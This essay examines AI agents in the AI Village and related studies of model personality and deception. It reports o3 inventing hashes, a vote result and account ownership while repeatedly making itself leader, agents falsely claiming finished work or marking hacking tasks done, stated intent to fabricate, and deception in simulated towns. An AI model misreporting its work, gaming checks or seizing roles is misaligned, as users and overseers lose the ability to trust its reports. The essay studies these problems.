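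She writes that none of the other agents have this habit. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was in the Village for about a day in May 2025, came close. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), o4-mini said the agents' story draft was about 4,500 words long without opening it, and Binksmith told it to stop making things up. During the search for the contact list that never existed, o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A computer calculates a hash from a file's contents, so a file that doesn't exist can't have one. Forgetting doesn't explain this very well, unless o3 had invented the hashes earlier too.

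o3 also kept putting itself in charge. While the agents were organising their event in a San Francisco park, humans in the chat urged them to elect a leader. 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3, Opus 4 voted against, and Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained by accident because it was stuck in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default and wrote a list of pros and cons to support that. Viewers then encouraged a public vote. When they asked for the result, o3 made one up in its own favour without checking. 3.7 Sonnet looked at the actual votes and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, which then gave up the position.

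It soon returned to management. It later insisted that it owned Opus's account on Typeform, a survey service, and that the account needed an upgrade. When the agents were supposed to be testing themselves on benchmarks, it took over the master tracking document and logged everyone else's progress.

Tekofsky guesses that o3 seems so deceitful because it invents placeholders and because it assumes by default that it owns things. The false vote count fits the first guess well enough, since o3 needed a number and didn't have one. Inventing Alex Doe also gave o3 no advantage, which suggests that it would invent things whether or not they helped it. But Tekofsky thinks o3 volunteered to be the leader, owner or bottleneck too often for coincidence, and a habit of inventing placeholders doesn't explain why it so often gave itself those roles.

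### Imaginary wins

The agents also misreported their own work when no outsider was involved. In July and August 2025 they had to design a set of benchmarks and then test themselves on it. Opus 4 went through the tests quickly and claimed to have completed more than 50, but Tekofsky found it had done only a fraction. It often produced a description of a document instead of the document itself, or a web page on which nothing worked. In one case it made a superficial attempt to test such a page, gave up, and reported success, including extra features it had imagined.

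3.7 Sonnet's reports were no more reliable. It claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had run no tests and had no robot. During the merchandise contest a few weeks earlier, it had reported sending outreach emails and having landing pages on Instagram and Google for its store, until a fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened.

In the games contest that August, Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong, the tile-matching game, without having matched any tiles. Tekofsky said in an interview that the Claude playing Mahjong praised its own moves in its chain of thought and described how they changed the board, though the real board never changed. Its private reasoning was as wrong as its public report, so it probably wasn't hiding anything. Tekofsky calls this play-acting. Sage prompts the agents to actually do things instead of pretending to, which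 she says helped but didn't eliminate the problem. In the same contest, 3.7 Sonnet realised it was making no progress, only days after the benchmark goal in which it had overreported "with abandon".

Some of these claims now appear in the project's own history. According to AI Digest's timeline, Opus 4.1 "likely" won the games contest by finishing Mahjongg Solitaire, and Opus 4 "blazed through 50+ benchmarks". Sonnet 4.5 wrote those summaries and seems to have taken the agents at their word. In its summary of the poverty goal, it wrote that the NGOs sent no replies, but Heifer sent two rejections. AI Digest warns about errors in such summaries, and that warning should be taken seriously where they describe the agents' achievements.

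Play-acting is a less convincing excuse for a later case. In spring 2026, someone apparently on the Village team wrote in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that agents had cheated at a hacking exercise by simply marking its tasks as completed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to make the opposite mistake, reporting failures that weren't real. It had declared its idle game broken because the screen wouldn't scroll, though there was nothing to scroll to. This report was just as false as Opus 4.1's claim to have won at Mahjong, but nobody would suspect Gemini of lying because the report made it look worse.

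### The most honest agent

At the end of her November post for AI Digest, Tekofsky names Gemini 2.5 Pro the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far". Her best evidence is that its outreach emails were all truthful, but it sent only seven. The four Claudes attempted about 75 each on average, and in the puzzle-game campaign most of them stayed accurate for the first five to ten, so Gemini may have stopped before the point where the others went wrong.

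GPT-5 is a fairer comparison for Gemini, because each sent seven emails. GPT-5 repeated the Heifer endorsement and made up others, so Gemini did better, and sending only a few emails doesn't guarantee accuracy. But this compares only two agents, and GPT-5 was otherwise truthful as far as Tekofsky could tell, though it had been in the Village for only three months. o3 sent no outreach emails, but she guesses that any it sent wouldn't have been very truthful.

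The award also depends on what counts as honesty. Tekofsky admits that Gemini "still overreports", though perhaps less than the others. In the benchmark goal, it judged a dubious image to be a successful design for a "virtual stage". She also doesn't count its false bug reports against it, calling it reliable about the world but not about what counts as a bug. That is a large exception for an agent that spent so much time reporting bugs. Users need to know why a task failed, and Gemini was among the least reliable agents in the Village at explaining its failures.

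### Sixty-four stated intentions

The false claims led Sage to search the agents' reasoning more systematically. In November, Tekofsky had known of no cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. Her February 2026 review reports that the team went through 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries and found 64 such cases, or about 0.06%.

She described the cases that month in Cognitive Revolution's *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*. They sound rather petty, and most involve an agent saving face. Someone asks an agent for the link to a document, and the agent reasons that it doesn't know the link, so it will make one up. Or an agent discovers that it never did a task it was supposed to have done, acknowledges this in its chain of thought, and reports something else. A case counted only if the agent showed that it knew the information was untrue and gave it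 anyway.

Neither the review nor the podcast includes a count for each model. Tekofsky says only that the cases were spread across different models, and names DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and a GPT-4o, though she doesn't remember which GPT-4o. The mention of GPT-4o is doubtful, because the podcast's transcript is machine-made and GPT-4o spent only about two weeks in the Village. DeepSeek-V3.2 joined in December 2025, so she can't have found cases from it in November. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been there since April, and its presence among the 64 weakens the case for giving it the honesty award. She doesn't say whether any Claude was among them, so we can't tell from the search which family is the most honest.

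The 0.06% is also not a rate of lying, because most of an agent's steps are clicks and keystrokes made when nobody is asking it anything. A meaningful rate would count only the occasions when the agent had something to cover up, and Tekofsky gives no such figure. The search could also find only what an agent put into its reasoning and what survived in the summary, so it would have missed most of the falsehoods described above, including the Heifer emails, the placeholders that o3 had forgotten were fake, and the Mahjong game.

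Experiments outside the Village suggest that a model's honesty depends heavily on the setting. In *When Agents Lie*, models playing repeated games wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, which is evidence against treating honesty as a fixed trait. Most broken announcements were planned, including more than 90% under the conditions with the most deception. But asking models for a plan probably leads them to make one, and agents in the Village aren't asked. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed any mention of deception or strategy from a resource-gathering simulation and let GPT-5.4 agents talk freely. The researchers still classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, and 21.65% when the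 agents were competing. Those rates don't carry over to the Village, but they show that deceptive messages can be common without any prompt to plan them.

Tekofsky thinks the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those of early 2025. The emails don't fit this trend well, because four Claudes wrote them in October and November, and two of the four had joined at the end of September or later.

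Her own use of the models also worried her. She had asked Opus to open about 60 news links and pick the best story, but it didn't open them all. When she tried the same task on other models, DeepSeek reasoned that 60 links were far too much work, skipped them, and produced an answer anyway. She doesn't count this as intentional deception, but she couldn't tell from the answer that the model hadn't done the reading, and realised she would have to check the chain of thought every time.

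### The saboteur game

In March 2026 Sage had the agents build a role-playing game together. A secret die roll each day could make any of them a saboteur, whose job was to slip references to eggs into the game. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the role on what it called ethical grounds, though it was also worried that the others would vote it out of the project. It played along when it got a second chance. GPT-5.1 made a plan, but hesitated and then forgot to sabotage anything. GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but the others grew suspicious because technical problems had made it quiet. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. The vote against GPT-5 was unanimous, and GPT-5 apologised.

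## Word counts, fresh-memory trials and how far the traits generalize

Tekofsky based most of her descriptions on what stood out to her in the logs. In September 2025 she tried a quantitative approach in *The AI Village in Numbers*, which analyses what 12 models wrote in the group chat over 24 weeks. The models ran for between 2 and 286 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each ran for more than 200 hours, and the other eight ran for 50 or less.

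### What the chat statistics count

Tekofsky measured mood with two word lists. VADER scores a text by its positive and negative words, and the NRC Emotion Lexicon links words to emotions such as joy, trust and disgust. For vocabulary she used the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The button is the problem" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio falls as an agent writes more, because common words repeat, so she plotted it against each agent's total output and looked for models above or below the curve. She also counted emojis, slang, contractions and words per sentence.

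OpenAI models led on the three qualities Tekofsky highlights. GPT-4o was the most cheerful. o3 had the richest vocabulary and was the only clear outlier. GPT-5 was the most formal, with the longest sentences, the least slang and no contractions. She connects o3's vocabulary with its wins in debates and Diplomacy, but it may instead reflect the time o3 spent on files and spreadsheets, which was much of its total. If the count treated file names and codes as words, nearly every one would have been new.

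Gemini 2.5 Pro's score shows how such counts can mislead. Despite its breakdown that summer, its average negative sentiment barely exceeded o3's and was lower than that of Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. VADER did pick up the episode, as Gemini's negative sentiment peaked around 15 July, about when it published its plea for help. But Gemini had written more words than any other agent, which diluted the effect of a bad fortnight on its average. A despairing bug report may also contain few words that VADER rates as negative.

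Tekofsky also asked whether OpenAI's lead on style could be luck. Six of the 12 models came from OpenAI. If every model is equally likely to lead on any measure, the chance that OpenAI models lead on three given measures is

(6/12)³ = 12.5%

That would be the right calculation if she had picked three measures in advance. But she looked at more than three and then highlighted the ones where OpenAI stood out. With six independent measures, the chance that OpenAI leads on at least three is

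1 − (1 + 6 + 15)/64 = 42/64 ≈ 66%

where 1, 6 and 15 are the numbers of ways to lead on none, one or two of the six. This figure is rough too, because the measures overlap. Avoiding contractions makes sentences longer, for example. Either end of a scale could also have counted as a win: o4-mini used the most slang and GPT-5 the least, and both are OpenAI models. And five of OpenAI's six models were in the group with 50 hours or less, where a small sample makes extreme averages more likely.

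Tekofsky acknowledges that the pattern may be spurious. She notes that GPT-4o was already known for flattery and o3 for persuasiveness, which fits their scores. This partly supports her descriptions of those two models, but it hardly shows a trait shared by OpenAI's models, since each scored highest on something different.

### The same models without their memories

The chat statistics can't separate a model's own traits from the effects of its history, because each agent had been reading its own notes for weeks or months. Sage can partly address this by starting a side village where the same models begin with empty memory files. A habit that appears there can't come from old notes, though it could still come from the scaffold.

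Tekofsky used a fresh-memory trial to follow up on her finding that the agents almost never used words for surprise. This seemed strange to her for colleagues working on a project together. As she recounts in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, she told fresh agents to surprise each other as much as they could, and they were soon building random number calculators. Months in the Village therefore don't explain the lack of surprise, although she never compared the agents with humans.

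In another trial, she asked agents with fresh memory to open a Twitter account. All the Claudes refused, either on ethical grounds or because they ran into a CAPTCHA, a test to keep bots out. GPT-5 kept trying. Tekofsky wrote for AI Digest that o3 made up a name and password. This is her best evidence that o3 itself tended to invent placeholders, since she saw it do so both with and without the accumulated memory.

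For the Claudes, the trial instead suggests that the refusals may have been a default that experience could override. Tekofsky says persistent agents sometimes lack objections that fresh ones have, and she isn't sure why. One possible reason is that staff had helped the agents in the main Village set up Twitter accounts, and a Claude whose notes record months of tweeting has little reason to object to having one. But Tekofsky doesn't say how many times she ran the trial, and a model may respond differently to the same request on another day.

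Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had separate memories, but when Sage asked them to start blogs, both gave their first essay the same title, about what it feels like to wonder whether you are conscious. They shared a chat, so one could have copied the other.

### A leader made to order

A goal from mid-2026 gave a sharper contrast between persistent agents and separate instances of the same models. Sage asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to fine-tune a leader for themselves, by training a model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. Tekofsky's July post, *AIs finetune their own leader*, reports that they asked for little. GPT-5.5 defined the leader as a manager who delegates tasks. Opus 4.7 proposed using a model so small that it could hardly operate the Village's interface. On their tenth attempt, the agents got a leader running that could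 only send a chat message.

On the third day, Sage told them to use the most capable model they could train, which was another Kimi K2.6. They trained it on 22 examples, although even a simple behaviour usually takes hundreds to teach. They had wanted a calm leader that built consensus, but the new Kimi gave orders, many in capital letters, and kept the others working on a dashboard of Village statistics for 20 hours over five days. They praised it to the end, although they could have voted it out at any point.

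Yet when Sage asked separate instances about good leadership, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended "Empowerment over Micromanagement", GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanaging, and Opus 4.8 listed self-awareness. The agents in the Village had run for dozens of hours before choosing their leader. Tekofsky wonders whether their choice was self-determination or drift, and writes that one run isn't enough to tell.

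Memory wasn't the only difference, because the separate instances only had to describe a good leader, while the Village agents had to build one. Many human managers praise empowerment and then micromanage. Giving fresh instances the same training job would be a fairer test. Kimi's behavior is a better hint of drift. The new leader was at first so confused about who it was that it struggled to speak, and the ordinary Village Kimi had a mild form of the same problem, which it hadn't had when it joined.

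### Three ways to take a personality test

Sage once gave the agents the goal of completing as many personality tests as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the most. The Claudes decided beforehand what their personality was and chose answers to match, which was easy because they already knew the tests. Tekofsky remembers only that the personality was "a very nice personality". The OpenAI models seemed confused and rushed through the tests, giving neutral answers to everything.

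Tekofsky thought only Gemini 2.5 Pro did the task very well. It looked for relevant experience in its memory before answering. Asked whether it preferred order or chaos, it would reason that it liked a neat computer, or that it sometimes had bugs and so wasn't always organised. Its answers therefore described one agent's memory file, including all the misclicks recorded there as bugs. The Claudes' answers described an intended character and the OpenAI models' answers described nothing, so comparing the three sets of scores would be pointless.

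### How far Tekofsky thinks the traits hold

Tekofsky says models have "fairly stable traits" and gives the example of Gemini 2.5 getting sad, which she says more people were running into. "Fairly stable" describes the Claudes better than the GPT models, which changed a great deal from GPT-4o to o3 to GPT-5.

She also expects some quirks to disappear very quickly. For example, agents would agree to wait quietly for one another and then keep posting in the chat, apparently unaware that they could just wait. For any trait, she asks whether it is stable or will be gone in a year. She compares describing the psychology of language models to describing human psychology over a couple of million years of evolution. Her chat statistics were four months old by the time of the interview, and she said she wasn't sure what the current models were doing.

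The leader goal shows how fast things change. In 2025 the agents designed a human experiment with at least 90 conditions, which needed a lab, funding and more than 200 participants. In 2026 they did the smallest version of the task they could.

In her review of 2025, Tekofsky calls events in the Village existence proofs, meaning they show that an agent can behave a certain way, though another run might turn out entirely differently. Each model has one persistent instance with one memory, so she can't tell whether a fresh Gemini 2.5 Pro would also come to blame bugs for its misclicks. The scaffold also affects performance, because most agents have to click through websites, and some might do much better with a direct connection to the same service. Weaker agents can also derail stronger ones. Kozobarich likewise describes the Village as a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

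Visitors also shaped the agents. Claude Opus 4, otherwise businesslike, briefly took on the persona of a Dungeons & Dragons villain after a visitor gave it the idea, back when anyone could write in the chat. A reader who didn't know this could easily have taken the villain for something hidden in Claude.

Tekofsky is also cautious about treating a pleasant character as evidence of alignment, meaning that a model's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. Her interviewer admitted feeling more optimistic about Claude because everyone finds it so kind, but recognised that a model could behave well in every test and badly if it were running a country. Tekofsky wasn't sure either, and said that charm could be "half of the puzzle". The Kimi episode gives some support to her hypothesis from the Village election about agreeable agents and bad leaders, since the other agents never voted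 Kimi out, though its project was harmless.

### Questionnaires and the yes-saying problem

Researchers outside the Village have given models many of the same kinds of test, and the results are a good reason to distrust the scores. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models, mainly on how they describe themselves but also on some choices in tasks about risk.

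Their method relies on questions that point in opposite directions. Someone prone to worry should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with both is probably just inclined to agree. On a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint, the researchers separate the trait from this bias as follows:

trait = 3 + (worry answer − cool answer)/2

bias = (worry answer + cool answer)/2 − 3

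A person who answers 5 and 1 gets a trait score of 5 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both gets an average trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. In practice, the researchers averaged dozens of questions of each kind. Bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation among 20,993 people, but 81–90% of the variation among the models. Five models answered every question with the same number. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average human.

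This method wouldn't have caught what happened in the Village. An OpenAI agent that answers 3 to everything shows no bias and seems to have an average personality. A Claude that has planned its personality will answer opposite questions consistently, so its answers would seem to come from a real trait.

Two other questionnaire studies seem more favourable to the idea of stable personalities. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that each model has a distinct profile that reappears in repeated tests, and that models from the same company can differ. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable traits, but its researchers didn't check them against behaviour. Neither result contradicts Meyer's team, because a model that habitually chose high numbers would also get similar scores each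 time. These findings matter less for Tekofsky than for anyone who relies on such tests, since she formed her views mainly by watching what the agents did.

### Style in conversation

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, measured models' style in single replies rather than asking models about themselves. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "poetic" or "methodical", without revealing which it had chosen. A second model read the reply and guessed the choice. After 10,256 rounds per model, they ranked 144 traits by how often the second model picked each one over the alternative.

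The nine models ranked the traits in much the same order. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.763, where 1 would mean identical order. The rankings were most alike at the top, with traits such as "structured", and differed most in the middle, where traits like "poetic" and "playful" fell. GPT-5.1 was closer in style to Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.906, the highest correlation of any pair) than to the earlier GPT-4o (0.831). "Poetic" fell from 29th place in GPT-4o to 124th in GPT-5.1. These differences agree with Tekofsky's view that the GPT models vary and that the newer ones are more muted.

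The researchers used Haiku 4.5 to represent Claude, though Tekofsky considers Haiku the odd one out among the Claude models. A model's style can also be a poor guide to how it behaves. Every model ranked "sycophantic" among its 15 least preferred traits, yet agents in the Village, including some running on the same models, tend to go along with whatever other agents propose.

Within the Claude line, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) found small but detectable differences between models. Anthropic had Claude label the values expressed in its replies in 309,815 real conversations, then compared three models while controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential, while Opus 4.7 was more cautious and more likely to criticise a user's work. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.6 and Opus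 4.7 leaned in opposite directions, about a third of a standard deviation apart. That gap is small enough for Tekofsky to find the Opus models much alike, though some users noticed that Opus 4.7 hedged more. This too is a measure of style, so it can't show whether either model would finish a job.

### Crimes and lies in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the closest outside comparison with the Village, measured agents' actions. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. For each single-model town, the table gives the number of agents alive at the end and crimes as a share of all actions.

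| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crime rate among its own kind | Crime rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |

The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), Fortune's May article on the study, called Claude the safest, which is true of crimes. But the Claude town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. In nearly all of them, agents begged for credits while hiding the ones they had. The Gemini town had five confirmed cases and another eight that the researchers couldn't check.

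Much of this resembles what Tekofsky saw in other models from the same companies. The Claudes organised themselves well, made false claims that helped them, and approved 98% of what they voted on. The Gemini agents kept up elaborate stories with no basis in the state of their world. The GPT-5-mini agents never coordinated or cast a vote, and all of them died. Grok is an exception, because Tekofsky found Grok 4 bland, while the town run by Grok 4.1 Fast turned to violence and arson and died out within four days.

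The mixed town supports her point that an agent's companions shape its behavior. Grok's crime rate there was about a tenth of its rate among other Groks, which the researchers attribute to the more law-abiding majority around it. They caution against ranking the models because they used cheap versions and report one representative run per town. Repeated runs did end in broadly the same way.

Deception also differed between the single-model towns and the mixed town. In the single-model towns, Claude agents deceived one another more than agents of any other model did, but none of the 12 cases the researchers confirmed in the mixed town came from a Claude agent. Only two of the mixed town's ten agents were Claudes, so this may have been chance.
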